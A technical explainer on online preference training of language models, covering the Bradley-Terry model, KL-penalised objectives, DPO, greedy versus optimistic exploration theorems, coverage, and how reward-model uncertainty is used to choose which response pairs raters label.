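# Active preference elicitation and optimistic exploration in online alignment of language models

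## How language models are trained on preferences, offline and online

Online alignment trains a language model on preferences between its own responses, collected during training. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training makes responses like the chosen one more likely, then the updated model writes new responses and the rater judges some of them. Offline alignment is simpler and uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training.

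Collecting preferences during training requires deciding which responses to show raters, because ratings cost money and a model can write far more responses than anyone will read. One option is to sample responses from the current model and label them without further selection. Researchers have also proposed choosing the comparisons from which the model should learn the most, and changing the training so that the model writes responses whose quality is still unknown. All of these are variations on a training loop called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

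### From a pair of responses to a reward

Before preference training, a language model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers to requests. This starting model is called the reference model, written pi_ref. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes what preference training teaches as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

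For each prompt, the model produces two responses, and the rater's choice between them is the preference label. Raters compare responses rather than score them because consistent comparisons are much easier to give than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The labels are still noisy. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested themselves on choices among four texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

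To turn choices into something a training algorithm can maximise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y1 beats y2) = sigma( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Because only differences in reward matter, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

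A reward model estimates r. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log sigma( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over the labels. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

Preference labels constrain a reward model only on responses similar to those the raters compared, so two reward models can fit the same labels equally well and still disagree about a very different response. That disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Raters' choices also contain randomness that more data would not remove. If two responses are equally good, the hundredth label on the pair is still a coin toss.

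### The KL penalty and the optimal policy

With a reward model in hand, the next step is to change the policy so that it earns more reward. The standard objective is to maximise

(expected reward of the policy's responses) − beta × KL(policy, pi_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

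Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward estimate is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the writing coherent, since they had asked raters to judge only style. It is less clear how strong the penalty should be. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight at 0.001 and thought they might not have needed it.

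In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues this objective by sampling responses, scoring them and shifting probabilities in small steps. But the objective also has an exact solution:

pi*(y | x) = pi_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times an exponential function of the reward, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

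The exponential can move the optimal policy far from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, their rewards are 0 and 1, and beta is 0.1. The first response keeps its weight of 0.99, because exp(0) is 1. The second gets a weight of 0.01 × exp(10), or about 220.3. After dividing by the sum of the weights, the optimal policy gives the second response a probability of about 99.6%. Compared with the reference model, this policy raises expected reward by about 0.99 and incurs a KL penalty of about 0.46. If beta were 1, the second response would have a probability of less than 3%.

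So with a small beta, the best policy can be very different from the model that supplies the first samples. In this example, two independent draws from the reference model are both the common response 98% of the time, and we learn nothing about the rare one from a label on two identical responses. Researchers disagree about whether this happens often with real language models.

### Direct preference optimization

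Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution to do without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = beta × log( pi*(y | x) / pi_ref(y | x) ) + beta × log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The remaining term, beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, is called the implicit reward. In the example above, the implicit rewards are about −0.54 for the common response and 0.46 for the rare one. Neither equals the true reward, but their difference is 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

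Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

loss = −log sigma( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected ).

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. Their version trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning or sampling from the policy. However, the loss does not depend on where the pairs came from, so it also works for new pairs.

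### Offline, iterative and online collection

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF by the data available. Offline methods have only a pre-collected set of preferences, while online methods can collect more during training. Online methods differ in how often they update the model. The strictest form updates it after each new preference pair, before collecting the next. Updating a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies a coarser form, iterative RLHF, which collects a large batch of comparisons with each version of the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama series among the systems for which iterative training has proved effective.

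Labels have been gathered during training since the modern form of the loop began. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. While the agent learned from the reward model's predictions, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and supervised learning refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Results were poor when the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

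Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to language models, using a version of GPT-2. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with online labels to the offline one 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a positive or descriptive style, collecting labels online made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the style tasks needed very little data.

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran the loop roughly weekly. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new labels with the old, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They called this "online" but noted that the usage was unconventional because they trained a new model each time. Others would call it iterative. To check that the gains did not come just from more data, they did two training runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. One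 used only data from early models, and the other used an even mix of early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second run's responses. The final reward model matched 74% of choices on the early data but 67% on the data from updated policies, which suggests that telling good responses from slightly better ones is harder.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses of "online", one for responses and one for judgements. Sampling is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and feedback is online when the rater judges them during training. Applying a reward model trained on old comparisons to new responses makes the sampling on-policy, but the reward model has not been trained on labels for such responses. Guo and colleagues avoided this by asking a large language model to compare two new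 responses at every step. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained by offline DPO in 64% of cases and preferred the offline one in 8%, and the rest were ties. However, the two policies differed in the source of their labels as well as the timing, because the offline labels came from people and the online ones from a model.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the rater fixed and varied only how often the model that writes the responses was refreshed to match the model being trained. This ranged from after every training update (fully online) to never (offline). The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using one reward model for all labels on open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a stronger model judges answers, the win rate was 53% offline,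 82% with a refresh every 10 updates and 83% fully online. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing after every one. This is fairly good evidence that some refreshing matters a lot and that constant refreshing adds little, at least for a model of this size with an automated rater.

### Who supplies the labels

Frequent refreshing is much easier when the rater is a machine. Human labels mostly come from paid workforces. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of the book, describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Even a small contract costs around $500,000, and specialised work such as mathematics must be booked weeks ahead. This timetable suits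 iterative collection but more or less rules out an update after every label. Guo and colleagues called human labelling at each training step prohibitively expensive.

AI judges fill much of the gap. A developer can change their criteria by rewriting a prompt. When Guo and colleagues prompted their judge to prefer shorter responses, average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. These judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers had theirs rate each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

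A reward model can also replace the rater. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt, scored them all with a reward model, and used the best and worst as the chosen and rejected pair. Some experiments combine these substitutes. For the task of writing plans for alignment experiments, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 in place of the scarce expert and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy and the everyday reward model.

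Lambert reports that academic studies find synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, while leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Experiments on exploration often use one model as the rater and another as the final judge, so a measured gain may reflect agreement between models more than what people would prefer.

### Passive exploration, active elicitation and optimism

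Choosing what to show the rater is a contextual dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and observes only the payoff of the chosen action. In the dueling version, the learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. "Contextual" means that the best action depends on a context that arrives each round. For language models, the context is the prompt, the actions are responses, and the preference label shows which response won.

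Theorists often measure success in a bandit problem by regret, the total shortfall in value across all rounds compared with the best policy. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) aim instead for a final policy whose value is within a small margin of the best. The choice of target affects how much exploration looks worthwhile, because regret counts every poor response shown to a rater against the method, whereas if only the final policy matters, the only loss from a poor response is the label used on it.

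Discussions of this problem often run together three ideas:

- Passive exploration relies on the randomness of the current model's sampling to produce new responses. Online DPO in its basic form works this way: sample two responses, label them, update. Xie and colleagues prove that it can fail badly when the reference model rarely gives the best response.
- Active elicitation chooses prompts or response pairs for labelling because their labels should be informative. Christiano and colleagues did this from the start. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show, and sent people the pairs on which the reward models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.
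- Optimism means acting as if an uncertain response were as good as the data allow, so that the model produces it and the rater tests it. In practice this usually involves an exploration bonus, a term in the reward or the training loss that favours uncertain or rarely produced responses.

Suppose that a common response A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and a rare response B has an estimated reward of 0.6, give or take 0.8. Two other rare responses, C and D, are each at −1.5, give or take 0.8. Passive exploration will mostly produce A. A rule based only on disagreement will compare C with D, because the estimates put the chance of C winning anywhere between 17% and 83%. Optimistic exploration will select B, because its reward could be as high as 1.4. It won't select C or D, since both are worse than A even at the top of their ranges, and learning which of the two is better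 does little to improve the policy.

The methods also act at different points in the loop. Active elicitation usually selects from responses the model has already written, so it cannot find a response the model never writes, whereas optimism changes what the model writes. A system could use both, and papers do not always distinguish them by name. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has "active preference elicitation" in its subtitle, but its method is a form of optimism. It adds a term to the training objective and makes no explicit estimate of uncertainty.

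## When sampling from the current model is enough

Deliberate exploration makes training more complicated and requires more computation, so it is worthwhile only if it does better than plain sampling from the current model. Xie and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to write a novel and correct proof by chance, and a rater cannot reward a response that never appears. But a language model already samples at random, and the KL penalty keeps it from concentrating on one response too early. Theorists have proved results supporting both views.

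### An example in which passive exploration fails

Xie and colleagues' negative result uses a single prompt with two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. The reference model gives the better response with a small probability, ε = exp(−1/(8 beta)). The only policies available are the reference model and the optimal policy. After each label, online DPO selects whichever has the lower DPO loss on all the labels so far.

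Training starts from the reference model, so both sampled responses are the worse one with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. When the two responses are identical, their implicit rewards cancel and the loss is −log sigma(0) for every policy. The comparison therefore doesn't move the policy away from the reference model, and the next round starts from the same place. The probability of this happening T times in a row is still roughly a third when T is 1/(2ε), which is half of exp(1/(8 beta)).

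A policy that always gave the better response would get a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of beta × log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8. The reference model has no penalty, but its reward is at most 3/4, provided ε is no more than 1/2. After subtracting the penalty, the reference model is at least 1/8 worse. So, with a probability that does not shrink as beta does, every policy that online DPO produces in that time stays at the reference model and falls at least 1/8 short of the best policy. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

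The optimal policy minimises the loss equally well, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of the reference model. We should expect training to do the same, because a constant loss has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent starting from the reference model would not move. Adding an optimism term to the loss can remove this tie.

At a beta of 0.01, the reference model gives the better response about four times in a million, and online DPO can stay stuck for about 134,000 rounds. At 0.05, the reference model gives the better response 8% of the time, and the guarantee of failure lasts only 6 rounds. The proposition requires beta to be below about 0.087, and near that limit the guarantee lasts only two rounds.

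These values of beta are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all the rewards and beta by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the two rewards in the proof are R and R/2, the same steps give a shortfall of R/8 for exp(R/(8 beta))/2 rounds. Xie and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 in their experiment with a language model, which is too large for the proposition if rewards are at most 1. But if the better response had a reward of 10 and the common one a reward of 5, a beta of 0.1 would lead to the same 134,000 rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 means that raters prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, which seems plausible when one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

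The result also depends on a reference model that gets worse as beta shrinks. If we instead fix the chance of the better response at 1%, it will appear about once every 50 rounds at first, whatever beta is. A small beta makes very rare responses worth having, because the penalty for moving to them stays low. The example also has only one prompt, whereas in a real model, labels on other prompts change the policy too and may make the better response more likely before the model has ever produced it.

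### Coverage and coverability

The usual way to measure whether a reference model is good enough is the coverage coefficient. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the optimal policy's probability and the reference model's:

coverage coefficient = max over x, y of pi*(y | x) / pi_ref(y | x).

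Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance. It is about 100 in the earlier example of a response whose probability rises from 1% to 99.6%, and about 268,000 in Xie and colleagues' example with a beta of 0.01.

Coverability is a weaker requirement. It asks how well the best possible data-collecting distribution, which we can call mu, would cover every policy that training might choose:

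coverability = min over mu, max over pi, y of pi(y) / mu(y).

In the two-response example, if mu samples from the reference model half the time and from the optimal policy the other half, neither policy gives any response more than twice as often as mu does. Coverability is therefore at most 2, even though the coverage coefficient is in the hundreds of thousands. Coverability is so much smaller because it depends only on how much the candidate policies differ from one another, not on which reference model we have.

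Building the mixture above requires already knowing the optimal policy, so low coverability does not give the learner a good way to collect data. But it does mean there are few really different places to look, and a method that searches deliberately can exploit this. Xie and colleagues prove that with their optimism term, the number of labels needed grows with coverability instead of with the reference model's coverage.

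Coverability is hard to estimate for a language model. It can't exceed the number of possible responses or the number of candidate policies, but both are enormous. It is small only if the candidate policies are closely related.

### Why greedy sampling can work

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an algorithm can be efficient without a bonus for uncertainty, which seems to conflict with the case for optimistic exploration. In each round, a rater compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The algorithm then fits a reward function to all the labels so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that reward were correct. They call this greedy because it uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty. The policy still samples at random, giving each response a probability proportional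 to pi_ref × exp(estimated reward / beta).

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. With high probability, the total regret after T rounds is then at most proportional to

exp(1/beta) × d × log(N T),

where d is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how many comparisons in a row can each reveal something that the earlier ones did not imply. The important part is that regret grows only with the logarithm of T. In ordinary bandit problems, the best possible worst-case regret grows with the square root of T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the square root by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5.

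The proof relies on the KL penalty limiting how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(reward / beta) and the normalising sum Z(x) both lie between 1 and exp(1/beta). For any such rewards, the optimal policy therefore gives each response between exp(−1/beta) and exp(1/beta) times the reference model's probability. This means a greedy policy always has a nonzero probability of sampling any response that the reference model can produce.

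Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a shorter argument that also removes the eluder dimension from the bound. It is easiest to follow when the rater gives scores, and they extend it to preference labels:

1. The regret in one round is at most 1/beta times the average squared error of the reward estimate. The error enters as a square because the policy changes smoothly with the estimate, and a small shift away from an optimum costs very little. In an ordinary bandit, a small error can make the learner choose the wrong action outright.
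2. After t rounds, the average squared error on the kinds of responses collected so far is of order 1/t.
3. Any two policies of this form differ by a factor of at most exp(2/beta) in the probability of any response. The error on the responses that matter now is therefore at most exp(2/beta) times the error on the old ones.
4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

The total is proportional to (1/beta) × exp(2/beta) × log T × log(N T). The exponential factor comes entirely from the third step, because that step relies on data from policies that were not designed to find the right responses.

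Methods that use optimism avoid this factor. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that, in the simple case of K actions and no prompt, the regret of an optimistic algorithm grows in proportion to K/beta, and that no algorithm can do much better. When the penalty is very weak, the regret stops depending on beta and grows with the square root of K × T, as in an ordinary bandit.

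The table shows how quickly the greedy bound worsens when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The middle columns give only the part of each regret bound that depends on beta, and the last column shows how long the failure lasts in Xie and colleagues' example.

| Beta | Largest change from the reference probability | Greedy: (1/beta) × exp(2/beta) | Optimistic: 1/beta | Rounds online DPO can stay stuck |
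|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 7.4 | 1 | Outside the proposition's range |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 4.9 billion | 10 | Outside the proposition's range |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 4.7 × 10^18 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^43 times | 7.2 × 10^88 | 100 | 134,000 |

With these rewards, no policy of this form can lose more than 2 per round, so at a beta of 0.1 the greedy bound is uninformative until training has run for billions of rounds.

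Wang and colleagues' greedy bound can be lower than the optimistic bound for general reward functions, because the optimistic bound still contains the eluder dimension. Over a million rounds, the greedy bound is lower if the eluder dimension is above roughly 100 with a beta of 1, or above roughly 7 billion with a beta of 0.1. Wang and colleagues note that the eluder dimension can be large for rich classes of functions, and nobody has a useful estimate of it for language models, so comparing these bounds doesn't show which method is better in practice.

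All of these results also measure regret on the KL-penalised objective. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on this objective may do less well on reward alone.

### What the simulations tested

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, regret grew at a similar rate under greedy sampling and optimism, though greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret. The simulations had six fixed actions and represented actions and contexts as random vectors of five numbers. Beta was 1, and each run was repeated five times. With Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimistic baselines added an uncertainty bonus at one of two strengths. With a more general preference model, in which raters' choices need not follow from a reward, the baselines picked the second response through a small tournament among samples.

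This is weak evidence about language models, partly because there were only six actions and partly because beta was 1. At that beta, the optimal policy gives each action at most 2.7 times the reference model's probability, so any action it takes often is already fairly common under the reference model. Greedy sampling also converged when Wu and colleagues set beta to 1/2 and 1/3, but even at 1/3 the optimal policy can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 20.

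In a follow-up, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model and used ten actions. Greedy sampling remained competitive with the optimistic method, which they attribute to the randomness of the penalised policy. A third method, which more often samples responses whose probabilities are sensitive to errors in the reward, did best.

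Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test, because they varied beta from 2 down to 0.0005. Their problem had only three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, and the learner saw scores instead of preferences. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm when beta was large or moderate. As beta fell, the greedy policy concentrated on poor actions and sometimes stayed there, and the optimistic algorithm eventually overtook it.

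### Whether the two results conflict

We can check that the two theorems are compatible by running the greedy algorithm on Xie and colleagues' example. The algorithm draws its second response from the reference model, but this makes no difference while the current policy is also the reference model, so both draws are the worse response just as often as before. Such pairs carry no information about the reward gap, so the algorithm can keep estimating that the two responses are equally good. It then incurs a regret of at least 1/8 per round for half of exp(1/(8 beta)) rounds. At a beta of 0.01, the total is about 17,000, which is large but far below the greedy bound.

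Wu, Yang and colleagues left open whether greedy sampling needs the extra dependence on beta or whether a better proof could remove it. The example suggests that some exponential growth in 1/beta is unavoidable in the worst case, at least if ties are broken against the algorithm. The true exponent could still be much smaller than the one in the bound.

Optimistic exploration needs far fewer rounds on the same example. Ji and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus of sqrt(2 log(TK/δ) / n) to the estimated reward of an action tried n times, where δ is the allowed chance of error, and caps the total at 1. A response that has never appeared therefore keeps an estimate of 1. At a beta of 0.01, the policy switches to it once the optimistic estimate for the common response falls below 0.875. If the rater gives scores and δ is 0.05, this takes about 220 rounds instead of on the order of 134,000.

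So the disagreement is about whether language models are trained at values of beta where the greedy theorem gives a useful guarantee. The values in use suggest that they are not. If two responses differ in reward by 3, raters prefer the better one 95% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better response over the other by exp(30), or about 10 trillion. If passive exploration works well at such settings, the KL penalty is probably not the reason. More likely, the reference model already gives good responses fairly often.

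### The role of the base model

When a good response is rare, the model has to generate many responses to find it, and the rater may have to label them. Foster and colleagues count the generated responses and the labels separately. They study a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer, and they assume that an algorithm can learn about the model's possible responses only by sampling.

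For online DPO, the number of labels must be at least of the order of

min( coverage coefficient, exp(R_max / beta) ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Optimism can reduce the number of labels to one that depends on the number of features in the last layer and the accuracy required, and not on the reference model's coverage. However, Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework must draw at least as many samples as the expression above, however cleverly it explores. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from any of the candidate policies and not just from the base model.

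Suppose that a base model gives a good response once in 100,000 attempts. Deliberate exploration might find it with a few hundred labels, but the model would still have to generate about 100,000 responses. This saves a lot of human labeling if people supply the labels. It saves much less if a reward model can score a response with less compute than it takes to generate one, because passive exploration could then label everything it draws. The case for deliberate exploration is therefore strongest when labels are expensive and good responses are rare.

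Foster and colleagues also describe SpannerSampling, an algorithm that needs few labels and whose computation grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. It uses extra computation when generating responses, narrowing the search with the base model before collecting labels. They prove that methods that only modify the training objective, such as by adding a bonus to the DPO loss, and always explore with a policy from the original class can't match this in polynomial time. The results are for the worst case and a simplified model, so such a bonus could still help in practice, but they suggest it is unlikely to make up for a poor base model.

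On this view, improving the base model is a way to explore. If further supervised training raises the chance of a good response from one in 100,000 to one in 100, passive exploration will find it with an ordinary amount of data.

### Why online training beats offline training

Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gain from refreshing the model, but every method they compared sampled passively. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the model should also seek out unusual responses, though people sometimes cite the success of online training as evidence for exploration.

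Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why online methods clearly outperformed offline ones in their experiments at Google DeepMind. They tested two natural explanations, that the offline data leave out responses a good policy would give and that the responses in the data are of lower quality, but neither could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses raters would prefer, but worse at writing good responses.

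This fits neither theory very well. If missing coverage were the main problem in ordinary preference training, better coverage in the offline data should have closed much of the gap. The greedy theorem doesn't explain the advantage of online training either. Wu, Yang and colleagues also analysed offline training and found that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate as it does online, provided the data cover the reference model's responses. Data sampled from the reference model meet that condition, so there should be little need to sample from the current model in the range where greedy sampling is provably good.

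In practice, unlike in the theory, a network fits its labels only approximately, and gradient descent may not find the best policy for the estimated reward. Sampling from the current model provides labels on the mistakes that model makes. This could explain Tang and colleagues' finding that a model can be better at ranking responses without being better at writing them, although their experiments do not establish it as the cause.

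Xie and colleagues distinguish two problems with DPO. Offline DPO can do worse than online training because its data do not come from the current policy. Online DPO samples from the current policy in every round, but it still fails in the two-response example from their proposition because the reference model almost never gives the better response.

The baseline in Xie and colleagues' experiment shows how much passive exploration can improve a model on ordinary requests. They ran three rounds of plain iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with two sampled responses per comparison. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, the win rate rose from 9% to 23% after one round and 27% after three. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the score rose from 9 to 25. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 73% to 78% in the first round, then fell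 back to 73% by the third. Xie and colleagues warn that chat scores can vary by three or four points between training runs, but the overall chat gains are far larger. On these chat benchmarks, the starting model's own samples contained enough good responses for training to make rapid progress.

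## Choosing which prompts and response pairs to label

Plain sampling from the current model can improve it quickly, but it wastes labels on pairs whose outcome the reward model could already predict. Active elicitation tries to send raters only the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the current model.
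2. Estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each pair of responses.
3. Give each pair a score, using the uncertainty and sometimes the estimated quality of the responses.
4. Send the pairs with the highest scores to the rater.
5. Retrain with the new labels, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) labelled 128 pairs per round out of 4,000 candidates (about 3%) for a movie-review task. They restarted training from the original model each round, which takes more computation but makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the choice of pairs. The natural baseline is to label the same number of pairs at random.

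### Disagreement and near ties

Suppose we train four reward models on the same labels and use each one to predict the probability that a rater will prefer the first response in a pair. Their predictions agree for pairs A and B but not for pair C.

| Pair | Four predictions | Average | Variance | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
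| C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1 bit |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is. For an average prediction p, it is −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), which peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. A rule that picks the pairs with the highest entropy ranks B and C equally, because both have an average prediction of 0.5.

But only pair C is worth labeling. All four models predict that raters split evenly on pair B, so either label would fit every model equally well. On pair C, two of the models must be badly wrong. If we start by giving each model a probability of 25% and the rater picks the first response, Bayes' rule raises the probability of each model that predicted 0.9 to 45% and lowers that of each of the others to 5%. A label on A or B leaves all four at 25%.

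*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates from ETH Zurich, gives the general decomposition. The variance of the label is the variance between the models' predictions, which is epistemic, plus the average variance that the models predict from rater randomness. This sum is 0 + 0.25 for B and 0.16 + 0.09 for C. Entropy can be split the same way if we keep the four predictions separate. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0 bits for B and 0.53 bits for C.

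However, the models can agree and be wrong. If all four learned the same mistake about pair A, the variance would still be zero and the rule would never select that pair for labeling.

### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so most ensembles consist of several small output networks, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Training on the labels pushes the heads towards the same predictions on familiar pairs. A penalty for moving away from each head's random starting weights keeps their predictions different on unfamiliar pairs, so disagreement indicates missing data. Google DeepMind's experiments use a related design, the epistemic neural network.

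Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so the spread of raw rewards can be large even when the heads predict the same preference for every pair, for example if one head scores every response 10 points higher than another. *RewardUQ* adds a term that keeps rewards centred on zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and uses less compute. It switches off a random set of the network's units, and repeating the prediction with different sets produces a range of answers from a single model.

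A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and uses it to turn each response into a list of numbers, its features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the method keeps a probability distribution over the weights. In a common simplified form, the uncertainty about a pair is

uncertainty = sqrt( vᵀ H⁻¹ v ),

where v is the difference between the two responses' features, and H is lambda times the identity matrix plus the sum of v vᵀ over all the pairs labelled so far. Lambda is a small positive constant. Suppose there are two features, lambda is 1, and we have labelled ten pairs that differ by 1 on the first feature only. Another pair of that kind has an uncertainty of 1/sqrt(11), or about 0.3. A pair that differs by 1 on the second feature has an uncertainty of 1.

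So this form of Bayesian uncertainty is also a distance in feature space, and it is large for pairs unlike those already labelled. Some methods replace the features with the gradient of the reward, which describes how much the response's reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly.

*RewardUQ* compared four of these estimates: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of small add-on sets of weights called LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from versions already trained as reward models. Training used three preference datasets, the largest with about 273,000 pairs, and testing used RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The main score rewards correct predictions and penalises wrong ones when the two responses' reward ranges do not overlap.

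The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, whereas most earlier work started from generic language models. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

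The study also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, the first response wins 80% of the time. On the two model sizes examined most closely, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for every method. The error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01, but this measure only penalises bounds that exclude the true frequency. A model that always set its bounds at 0 and 1 would score perfectly, so a low error for the bounds is weak evidence of good calibration by itself.

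*RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce the number of labels needed. Better calibration also does not necessarily improve selection, because a rule that picks the most uncertain pairs uses only their ranking. Dividing every uncertainty by ten could make the bounds far too narrow without changing which pairs the rule picks.

### Large or small reward gaps

A policy trained with DPO already assigns an implicit reward to every response, so the selection rules that need the least computation use only the gap between two responses' implicit rewards. Researchers have tried selecting the pairs with the largest gaps and the pairs with the smallest.

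Muldrew and colleagues use what they call the certainty rule, labeling the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large correction. In the first round the policy is still the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule cannot distinguish between pairs.

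They also tried a rule based on the entropy of the model's responses, rather than of the preference label. It favours prompts whose eight sampled responses have a low average log probability. Because log probability is summed over the words in a response, the rule probably also favours prompts with long answers. Their combined rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then chooses the pairs with the largest gaps.

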